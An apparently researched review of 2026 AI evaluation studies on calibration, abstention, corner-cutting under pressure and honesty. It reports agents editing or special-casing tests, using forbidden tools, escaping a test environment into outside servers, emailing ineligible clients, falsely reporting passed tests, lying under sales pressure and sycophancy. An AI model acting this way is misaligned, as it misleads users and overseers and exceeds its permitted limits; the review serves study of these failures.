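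A newer model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, but that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined models that search for answers and found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% or above but was right much less often than that.

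The Ultra version of GPT-5.6 Sol greatly overestimated its chances of solving open problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (August 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had it list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 61.7% for the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, but it settled only nine (10.3%), a calibration error of 51 points.

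Some of that gap comes from how the problems were selected. If a model's estimates are noisy, a list of the problems it rates as most promising will contain many that it has overrated. The estimates still had some value for ranking, with a ranking figure of 71%. The model settled four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. That would help a mathematician decide what to try first, but the ranking figure is very uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems.

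### Asking for confidence without an answer

Xu and colleagues suspected that producing an answer inflates a model's confidence in it. To avoid this, they used two separate prompts, a method they call answer-free confidence estimation. In one prompt, the model sees ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly, without answering them. In the other, it answers the questions without estimating its confidence.

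They compared this with two ordinary methods. In the first, the model gives an answer and a confidence score together. The second, a quiz format, has the model answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right. The table gives calibration errors in points, averaged over physics, chemistry and biology for the expert questions and over high-school and college level for biology, the easiest subject:

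| Model | Expert: answer and score together | Expert: quiz format | Expert: answer-free | Easy biology: answer and score together | Easy biology: answer-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 38.6 | 16.8 | 1.8 | 13.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 49.1 | 50.2 | 16.1 | 3.3 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 28.1 | 15.7 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

The quiz format is the fairest comparison because it also asks for one estimate per ten questions. Compared with that format, leaving out the answers cut the error on expert questions by 44% to 68%. But two of the three models became clearly underconfident on easy biology, so the method partly just lowers confidence regardless of difficulty. Only GPT-4o's confidence also became noticeably more sensitive to difficulty.

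Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models find hard. When it gave its answers and confidence scores together, it was 87% confident and 31% correct, a calibration error of 56 points. With the answer-free method, it was 25% confident and 36% correct. The reported calibration error for that method is 6 points, which is inconsistent with these averages because the error can't be smaller than the 11-point gap between them. An error of 11 points would still be a big improvement over 56.

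The method's main weakness is that it gives one estimate for ten questions, so a user can't tell which answer to distrust. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a newer approach that uses the model's own record on similar tasks to estimate confidence in a single attempt. It ranked right answers above wrong ones better than stated confidence did, even with difficulty held constant. Another model's record didn't provide the same information, which suggests that a model has to learn what is hard for it in particular.

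### Scores on very hard questions

The best-known very hard test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions across many subjects, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Scale Labs' leaderboard, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives each model's accuracy and its calibration error, using the formula that squares the gaps. When the test launched in early 2025, models typically scored below 10%, with calibration errors above 80 points. The rows below come from Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard, Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article (scores from May 2026), and the current leaderboard, last updated in September 2026.

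| Date | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | First place | 25.3% | 50 |
| 1 May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 |
| 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| 1 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| September 2026 | First place | 54.8% | 39 |
| September 2026 | Second place | 46.5% | 20 |

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. The second-placed model in September had almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro but less than half the calibration error. Its average confidence was at most about 67%, so it must have expressed substantial doubt. However, the exam has no set of easy questions for comparison, so these scores can't show whether calibration gets worse as questions get harder.

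Two features of the exam make models look worse than they are. Its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had got wrong, which counted heavily against the models tested at launch. The answer key also contains mistakes, so some confident, correct answers are marked wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected 1,143 questions or their solutions and rescored several models in February 2026. The calibration error fell from 45 to 36 for GPT-5.2, from 40 to 32 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 56 to 49 for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the error remained, even though models helped to check the corrections, which may have biased the new key towards their answers.

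### Does the model decline to answer when it should?

A model that has low confidence in its answer can abstain by saying it doesn't know. Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only raise the score. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, argues that this encourages developers to build models that always guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that instead adds points for right answers, deducts the same amount for wrong ones and gives zero for abstaining.

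If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so it should answer only when p is above 50%. The model in the invented example would answer the hard questions because its confidence is 80%, but its true accuracy is 45%, so it would lose an average of 0.1 points per question.

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score (right minus wrong answers) of only 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, roughly two thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Its accuracy works out at about 59%, but it was much better at declining to answer, giving wrong answers to just 11% of the questions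 it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Argon, that share was only 4%.

Models also seem to use real information about how likely they are to answer correctly when they decide whether to abstain. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models on four question sets. In all 16 combinations, the models abstained more often on questions they had earlier got wrong than on those they had got right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a model's confidence predicted whether it would abstain on SimpleQA, and adding the question's general difficulty did not detectably improve the prediction.

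Models might not use that information if they aren't rewarded for abstaining. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* gave no credit for abstaining, and none of the models it tested, which came from six leading developers, declined to answer. They stated 72% of their wrong answers with at least 80% confidence.

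## Do models cut corners when a task is very hard or impossible?

Many models cut corners on very hard or impossible tasks, but difficulty alone doesn't explain when. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor or an email account, over many steps. Sometimes the permitted way of doing its task fails or takes too long, while a forbidden shortcut would work. The agent can then report failure or break a rule, much as a model facing a hard question can abstain or guess. Reward hacking means meeting the measure of success without doing the task, for instance by deleting a test that the model's program fails.

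Agents that cut corners can harm outsiders. In an OpenAI evaluation on a very difficult cybersecurity benchmark, agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company's private servers. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), who recount the incident in *Breaking Bad*, suspect that repeated failure pushes agents towards such behaviour. One incident can't confirm this, but several experiments offer relevant evidence.

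### Coding tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in tasks from two established coding benchmarks so that no correct program could pass them. One version changed a single expected value, and the other kept the original test but added one that contradicted it. The instructions told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. The baseline is therefore 0%, the score an honest agent should get.

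On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short programming puzzles, it passed only 2.9% of the versions with one wrong value. Some agents passed by editing the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected value. A few of these passes may be honest mistakes. Claude Opus 4.1 once defended the wrong behaviour as necessary for compatibility with older software, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task.

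The impossible versions of harder tasks produced less cheating than those of easier tasks. Part of the reason may be ability, because only successful cheats count and cheating in a large, unfamiliar program takes some skill. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that cheating simply increases with difficulty.

Models also cut corners on tasks that can be completed without doing so. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and seven agents avoided them in only 42.9% of runs. In the runs that two judge models both classed as reward hacking, six of the seven agents usually showed that they recognised the shortcut as a shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so every time, but it explicitly questioned whether the shortcut was valid in only about a third of these runs.

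### Adding pressure to a blocked task

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on 979 invented workplace tasks. The tasks covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself without permission. Each task came with two simulated tools, one safe and one forbidden. The system prompt named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error that the model could not fix, so only the forbidden tool could finish the task.

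The agent first had up to 12 steps without pressure. It then received up to 12 pressure messages, with a stronger one each time it gave up or used another 12 steps. Each run used one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent itself, offers of more power, or weaker oversight. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. The senders also rose in rank, from automated systems to top executives.

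The table shows how often some of the models used the forbidden tool at any point in a run. In the last column, the tool had a harmless-sounding name but the same function and warning.

| Model | No pressure messages | Up to 12 messages | Up to 12 messages, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
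| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly about the rule, the models correctly answered in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool.

The safe tool fails in the baseline too, so the rise from the first column to the second can't come from the blocked route alone. But it doesn't measure the effect of pressure alone either, because the baseline has one round of up to 12 steps and the full run has 13. Suppose GPT-4o had the same 4.7% chance of misusing the tool in every round, however strong the message. Over 13 rounds it would misuse the tool in

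1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ ≈ 46.5%

of runs, which is almost exactly the observed figure. The same sum gives at least the observed rate for every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash, where it gives 39% and the observed rate is 78%. (The sum probably overstates the effect of repetition, since some tasks are more tempting than others and repeated chances add less when the risk is concentrated in a few tasks.)

The pressure clearly affected Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it is hard to say how much it affected the other models. More than 90% of GPT-4o's misuse came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages had some effect. But GPT-4o also gave up in about half of the rounds, and each time the researchers' script sent it another message instead of letting it stop. A neutral request to try again might have had some of the same effect. A control run with 12 neutral messages would show how much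 of the misuse was due to the pressure itself.

### When breaking the rule brings success

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) examines whether agents gain anything by breaking rules. Jiang and Tang adapted three agent benchmarks, added a medical scenario, and imposed strict rules that conflicted with what the user wanted. The table shows the share of rules each basic agent followed and the share of tasks in which it reached the goal. Low pressure is the baseline.

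| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Goal reached, low pressure | Goal reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

All five models kept fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents sacrifice safety to get the job done, and GPT-4o's results fit that account. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fit it less well, because that model broke the most additional rules and still reached fewer goals. (When no permitted solution existed, a well-explained refusal counted as reaching the goal.)

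High pressure here combines a blocked route with an urgent user, so the averages don't show which of the two makes behaviour worse. One example separates them. An agent has to get a user to Tokyo by 9:00 under a rule that forbids air travel, and the fastest train arrives five hours late. When the prompt emphasises urgency, the agent books a flight as an exception. Without that emphasis, it explains that no permitted route exists. The task is equally impossible both times, so the comparison isolates the effect of urgency, but it is only one case.

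Jiang and Tang also shielded the planning part of the agent from the failed attempts and the urgent messages. With this shielding, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule-keeping fell by 12.5 points instead of 22.4, and GPT-4o's fell by 14.6 instead of 16.6. Most of GPT-4o's fall therefore probably has some other cause, such as the conflict between the rule and the goal.

### A manager who wants a bigger number

Pressure at work is often vaguer than an impossible deadline. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager and assigned an agent running on a DeepSeek chat model to email quarterly results to clients. The system prompt limited the emails to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the main dataset, 14 of 415 contacts qualified.

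In ten baseline runs without pressure, the agent applied all three limits from its first search. The only ineligible people it emailed were a few whose duplicate records contradicted each other. In the pressured runs, a manager complained up to six times that the agent had reached too few people. The manager became more insistent but never lifted a limit or named an ineligible group. The most forceful message was a demand for "a serious number by end of day".

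After six messages, the agent searched beyond the permitted group in all 15 runs but emailed people outside that group in only four. With three messages, it emailed people outside the group in two of 15. (The abstract gives two of 15 for the six-message version, but the results table gives four.) The effect on searches is clear, but the effect on emails is uncertain because four runs out of 15 could easily differ from none out of ten by chance. Someone who checked only the sent emails would also have missed most of the change in behaviour.

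In another 15 runs, the system prompt stated only that the agent helped with client communications and quarterly reporting. Under the same six messages, the agent emailed ineligible people in 13 runs and reached 220 people in the worst one. Voroshilov concludes that writing the limits down matters more than the choice of model. The gap between four runs and 13 is too large to put down to chance, so the limits evidently helped, but nearly all the runs used a single model, which leaves little basis for comparing the two effects. No run tested the vague prompt without pressure from the manager, so it is also unclear how many of the 13 breaches that pressure caused. An agent that has never seen the limits might email the wrong people even without pressure, which would be a different fault from cutting corners.

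### Difficulty or the demand for success?

The best evidence comes from experiments that keep a task impossible but change what counts as an acceptable way to finish. Zhong and colleagues tried several prompts on the programming puzzles with contradictory tests. With instructions to follow the description and pass all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. Removing the instruction to pass the tests made little difference, and both still cheated more than 85% of the time. A stricter prompt gave the agents an acceptable way to fail, which was to stop and report any flawed test. With that prompt, GPT-5 cheated only 1% of the time and o3 33%.

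On the larger software tasks, stricter wording helped much less, cutting GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. The agent could explain the problem, but the run continued and it kept receiving reports of failed tests. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run immediately by flagging the task for a human. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Since the tasks were still impossible, much of these two models' cheating seems to depend on having no accepted way to give up. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

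It is less clear whether the emotional tone of a demand matters. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B four impossible coding tasks, such as adding up a list of any length in a fixed time. The model has 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a tenth as many as the smallest models in PropensityBench. After the first attempt, Usman gave the model its test results with one of eight framings. Usman ran each framing 20 times and searched the final replies for words that suggested a shortcut or an admission that the task was impossible.

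| Framing | Shortcut wording | Honest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Curiosity | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Encouragement | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Shame | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Approval | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Threat | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Urgency | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Pressure | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The pressure framing stands out, but it also told the model that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable". The calm framing asked for the most truthful answer, and the curious one said the task was impossible. The differences between these three may therefore mostly reflect the model following instructions. Shame, threat and urgency come closer to purely emotional pressure, but their counts of 0, 2 and 3 are too small to distinguish from the calm framing's 0. Usman also acknowledges that explicit permission seems to be a stronger trigger than general stress.

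With only 20 runs, the 95% interval around 11 of 20 is wide, at about 34% to 74%, and 7 honest replies can't be statistically distinguished from 6 or 4. The runs also covered only four tasks, with five attempts at each. The word search can also miss shortcuts. Under the approval framing it found no shortcut wording, but the code passed every visible test in ten runs. Since no correct solution exists, that code probably broke the task's constraint without mentioning it. In a separate set of runs, pressure again produced more shortcut wording than calm, both in this model and in one with 2 billion parameters. This makes the basic contrast more believable, but the prompt still contained the permission.

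### What changes inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the effect of repeated failure in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left a pattern for each one, such as "desperate". Researchers can measure how strongly a pattern is present. They can also test whether it affects behaviour by adding it to the activations or subtracting it, which they call steering. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that these patterns don't imply that the model feels anything.

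Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that, in one example of an impossible coding task, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failure, spiked when Claude considered cheating and subsided once the cheat had passed the tests. Across a set of similar tasks, adding the "desperate" pattern increased cheating and adding "calm" reduced it. With "desperate" added, the written reasoning sometimes stayed composed while the model cheated more, so someone who read only the text could miss the warning signs.

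Desperation and difficulty tend to occur together, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tried to separate them. They had models write stories about everyday tasks going badly or well, without emotional words or any cheating, and used the difference in activations as a pattern for "this task is going badly". They made other patterns for comparison, including one for impossible tasks and one for hard tasks that were still making progress. Then they subtracted each pattern, at the same strength, from Qwen3.6-27B on one impossible coding task:

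| Pattern subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Nostalgia (an unrelated emotion) | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is going badly | 39% |

Subtracting the patterns for difficulty and impossibility helped barely more than subtracting the one for nostalgia. Reducing the "going badly" pattern kept the model submitting honest attempts for longer, even though it still identified the tests as impossible for any program to pass. Difficulty therefore seems to matter less for this model than how it represents its own lack of progress.

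The effect is less certain in ordinary use. Before Qwen cheated, the pattern rose by only about a tenth as much as steering changed it. Most of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which other runs cheated. Steering also reduced cheating in two other models, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. But in GPT-OSS-20B the pattern was as strong in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, so it could not be used to predict cheating. On a different task, with unclear rules on whether copying a competitor's file was allowed, steering did not change Gemma's behaviour.

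When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues doubled the amount they subtracted to steer Qwen, cheating fell to zero, which would earn a perfect score on a benchmark that counted only cheating. But in 13 of 20 runs, the model now repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even immediately after a message that it had failed.

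## Do models stay honest when the truth is costly or unwelcome?

The best recent models seldom contradict what they treat as true when a prompt rewards a falsehood, but many others do, especially when the company deploying them wants a sale. Emotional wording alone has had smaller effects. To measure this, researchers have to distinguish lies from mistakes, which they can rarely do from the text of a reply alone, as with the steered Qwen model's false report of a passed test.

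### Separating lies from mistakes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by asking models about the same fact with and without pressure. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and is intended to make someone accept it as true. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt favours a particular answer. People disagree about whether this is belief in the human sense, but the comparison only requires the answers to be stable.

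The benchmark's official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, gives an example of a neutral question, which asks whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. In an invented version of the full test, a system prompt makes the model a sales assistant for a tour company whose brochure promises mammoths at the zoo. A customer then asks whether the mammoths are real.

1. The model answers the customer once, under pressure to make the sale.
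2. In separate conversations without the sales role, it answers the neutral question three times, then two related questions, such as whether mammoths are extinct.
3. A judge model reduces each answer to "yes", "no" or no clear position, and a simple program compares the results.

| Belief, from the neutral questions | Statement to the customer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No mammoths | No mammoths | Honest |
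| No mammoths | Real mammoths | Lie |
| No mammoths | "You'll see amazing animals!" | Evasion |
| Real mammoths | Real mammoths | Honest but mistaken |
| Real mammoths | No mammoths | Lie, although the statement is true |
| Answers keep changing | Anything | No belief, so no lie |

MASK measures accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the facts.

The honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model that dodges every question scores 100%. In the comments on *The MASK Benchmark*, a LessWrong post that introduced the test, one of the test's creators defends this choice on the grounds that an evasive model has asserted nothing false. The creator concedes in the same comment that the test also counts lies of omission as evasion, so a sales assistant that talked about the elephants and let the customer keep believing in mammoths would lose no points.

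### Early 2025 results

Ren and colleagues ran 30 models on 1,500 items. They published 1,000 of the items and kept 500 private to detect models that had trained on the public ones. People wrote the pressure prompts because prompts written by models were repetitive and weak. Some prompts ask for a press statement or a grant proposal that would read better with a false figure. Others give the model a fact in private and encourage it to tell the user something else. The table shows six of the ten models in the main results, including the most and least honest. "Neither" covers evasions and cases where the model had no stable belief.

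| Model | Lied | Honest | Neither | Lied at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% | 21.6% | 50.4% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% | 27.7% | 38.9% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% | 20.8% | 25.7% | 67.4% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 71.2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B lied about equally often, but Claude stated its belief outright more than twice as often as Llama. The honesty score doesn't show this difference, which would matter to someone who needs a straight answer.

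The last column suggests that the lies cluster on particular prompts. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 26.6% chance of lying on every prompt, it would lie at least once in ten tries on about 95% of them. The actual figure was 42.1%, so the model must hardly ever lie on many prompts and often lie on others.

These figures don't estimate how often models lie in ordinary use, because the prompts were selected for drawing deception. Writers developed them against a set of existing models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a later filter kept only those that had drawn a deceptive reply. Small gaps between models also mean little. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated verdict 86.4% of the time, so roughly one verdict in seven was wrong. Errors at that rate could easily account for the 1.4-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but not the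 36-point gap between Claude and Grok 2.

Models trained at greater scale were more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. Part of the negative correlation arises because small models often have no belief to lie about. Llama 3.2 1B lied on only 13.1% of items, but it was accurate on just 23%, and on nearly three quarters it either evaded or had no stable belief. When Ren and colleagues left out items on which a model had no belief, the correlation with honesty weakened but stayed negative, and on the stricter ten-try measure it disappeared. The results are good evidence that scaling up did not make models more honest, and weaker evidence that it made them less honest.

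Ren and colleagues also tried two ways to improve honesty in Llama 2 models from 2023. The first, putting an instruction to be honest and truthful before the system prompt, raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8 points for the 13-billion-parameter one. For the second, representation engineering, they recorded how the model's activations differed between prompts that called for honesty and prompts that called for dishonesty, then trained a small set of added weights to push the model towards the honest pattern. This raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively.

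The smaller model originally lied on 21.5% of items, so the instruction would have cut its lies to about 9%. That is a large improvement, but the score would rise just as much if the model evaded more often as if it answered honestly more often. Neither method eliminated lying. The two models tested were old and got 40% or fewer of the facts right, so the results are a poor guide to how either method would work on current models.

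### Scores since then

The top of the leaderboard now looks very different from the early 2025 results. These scores come from the 500 private items:

| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| First place | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (with reasoning) | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 (with reasoning) | 87.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning) | 82.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 60.1% |
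| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 55.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 44.5% |

Most of this progress came by September 2025, when Scale AI's *MASK* page listed a top score of 96.1%. These scores measure the share of replies without a lie, so they include evasions and replies where the model had no clear belief. Scale Labs puts those at roughly 25% to 35% of replies. If that holds for the top-ranked model, it stated its belief plainly only 61% to 71% of the time.

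Newer models aren't always more honest. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model an honesty rate of 95.4%, against 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows a system prompt's instruction to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges that the falsehood would do little harm.

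An independent replication, *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, also found a split among the seven newer models it tested. Most still fitted the old pattern, in which honesty tends to fall as compute rises, but two were much more honest than the pattern predicts and also among the most accurate. The post is a preview and does not name those two. A very capable model can therefore be honest under this kind of pressure, which suggests that developers' choices in post-training matter more than scale. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also attributes a reduction in deception to honesty training.

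### Does emotional wording change the facts a model gives?

In most of MASK's prompts, telling the truth would hurt someone's plans. Emotion can make the truth unwelcome without giving the model any practical reason to lie. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (April 2026), Patel, Liang and colleagues added short emotional remarks to factual questions and to requests for feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems. The remarks expressed joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity, at intensities from 1 (a bit annoyed) to 10 (shouting in capitals). People wrote 17 of the remarks, and GPT-4o mini generated another 415 from those. GPT-4o mini was also the only model tested.

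The table's accuracy columns give the change in accuracy on factual questions, in percentage points. The positivity columns show how often a judge found the feedback more positive with the remark than without it, as a range across the three kinds of work. A score of 0.5 means no difference.

| Emotion | Accuracy, human-written remarks | Accuracy, model-written remarks | Positivity, human-written | Positivity, model-written |
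|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | +2.0 | +0.5 | 0.39–0.53 | 0.61–0.73 |
| Joy | +1.6 | +0.8 | 0.46–0.61 | 0.52–0.66 |
| Insecurity | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.22–0.27 |
| Anger | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.40–0.52 | 0.50–0.56 |

Accuracy fell by only a tenth of a point under anger, which is far too little to support Patel and colleagues' suggestion that the loss may be sycophancy towards a frustrated user. Without any emotional remark, accuracy ranged from 89% to 93% across the eight comparisons, a spread twice the size of the largest effect. The researchers ran no significance tests, and their main results average over intensity, so we can't tell whether a furious user gets worse answers than an irritated one. Emotional remarks probably had little effect on this model's factual accuracy.

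Feedback changed more, but not consistently. Patel and colleagues conclude that positive emotion increases sycophancy, and it seemed to when a model wrote the remarks. When people wrote the encouragement, the effect reversed for poems, with the score falling from 0.61 to 0.39. Insecurity made the feedback less positive in every case, although insecure users might seem the most likely to get false reassurance. The measure is also weak evidence of sycophancy, because a reply can match a cheerful user's tone while giving the same verdict on the poem. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the remarks, gave the feedback and judged it, so its tendencies could have affected the result at each stage.

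### Upset users and users who want reassurance

A better test of whether models tell unwelcome truths scores the verdict and ignores the tone. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, August 2026) gave nine open-weight models the same situations with eight different framings. One set consists of posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and counted a model as sycophantic if it sided with the poster. A second set has 3,777 statements that rest on an unsupported assumption, such as a claim to know why someone else is behaving badly, and agreeing with one of these also counted as sycophancy.

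The neutral framing gives only the situation. Another framing adds that the user is hurt or upset and overwhelmed, and another adds that the user really needs reassurance. The table shows how much the sycophancy rate changed from the neutral framing, in percentage points. Huang and colleagues also reworded each added line twice on a subset of the items, to check that the result didn't depend on one phrase.

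| Added line | Moral verdicts | Moral verdicts, reworded line | Unsupported statements | Unsupported statements, reworded line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurt or overwhelmed | +5.2 | +6.1 | −0.8 | +1.4 |
| Wants reassurance | +15.3 | +14.2 | +22.4 | +19.8 |

Distress made the models somewhat more likely to excuse the user. On the unsupported statements its effect was close to zero and changed sign with the wording, so there is no reliable evidence of an effect there. A request for reassurance had about three times the effect of distress on moral verdicts and a much larger effect on the statements. In real messages the two often come together, so an upset user may still get a less honest answer, but mostly because of what they ask for. (An explicit request for an independent judgment pushed the rates the other way.)

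These averages combine models that differ a lot. Huang and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity as the share of framing pairs that produce different verdicts. With eight framings there are 28 pairs, so an item scores 7/28, or 0.25, if one framing produces a different verdict from the other seven. An even split gives the maximum, 16/28, or about 0.57. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 0.234 on the unsupported statements, about what it would score if one of the eight framings changed its answer to nearly every statement. Qwen3-14B averaged 0.118 on the moral verdicts.

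A model with a low sensitivity score can still have a bad baseline. Qwen3-14B already sided with 42% of the authors under the neutral framing, which was a bigger problem than the effect of the user's distress in the pooled results. Siding with an author may also be sincere disagreement with the forum, but that defence is harder to make when the verdict changes and only the user's feelings have changed. All nine models have 70 billion parameters or fewer and none is among the current leaders, so the size of these effects may be different in larger or more capable models.

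### When the company wants a sale

Commercial instructions have produced much larger failures than emotional wording. *The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, March 2026) tested eight models as assistants that sell or recommend products. Its 32 scenarios covered healthcare, finance, law, travel and general shopping, and the options with the highest profit margins were also the most likely to harm the customer. Petrova and Burden ran each scenario at five levels of pressure, starting with a neutral prompt as a baseline, which their broader benchmark lacks. Intermediate levels included sales targets, and the most extreme prompt made revenue the only measure of success and banned caveats that might put a customer off.

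Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations from 1 (protected the user) to 10 (complied fully with the harmful aim). Petrova and Burden call a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure. The table gives the share of such failures under extreme pressure:

| Model | All scenarios | Healthcare | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
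| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 31% | 8% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 40% | 15% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 39% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 37% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 24% | 42% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 54% | 28% |

Six of the eight models failed catastrophically in 17% to 41% of cases. In one case, Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from seeing a doctor. Healthcare was the worst area for most models, but Gemini 3 Pro did worst on travel. Claude Opus 4.5 judged its own conversations, which could have helped its score, but on related transcripts GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro preferred the Claude models by similar margins.

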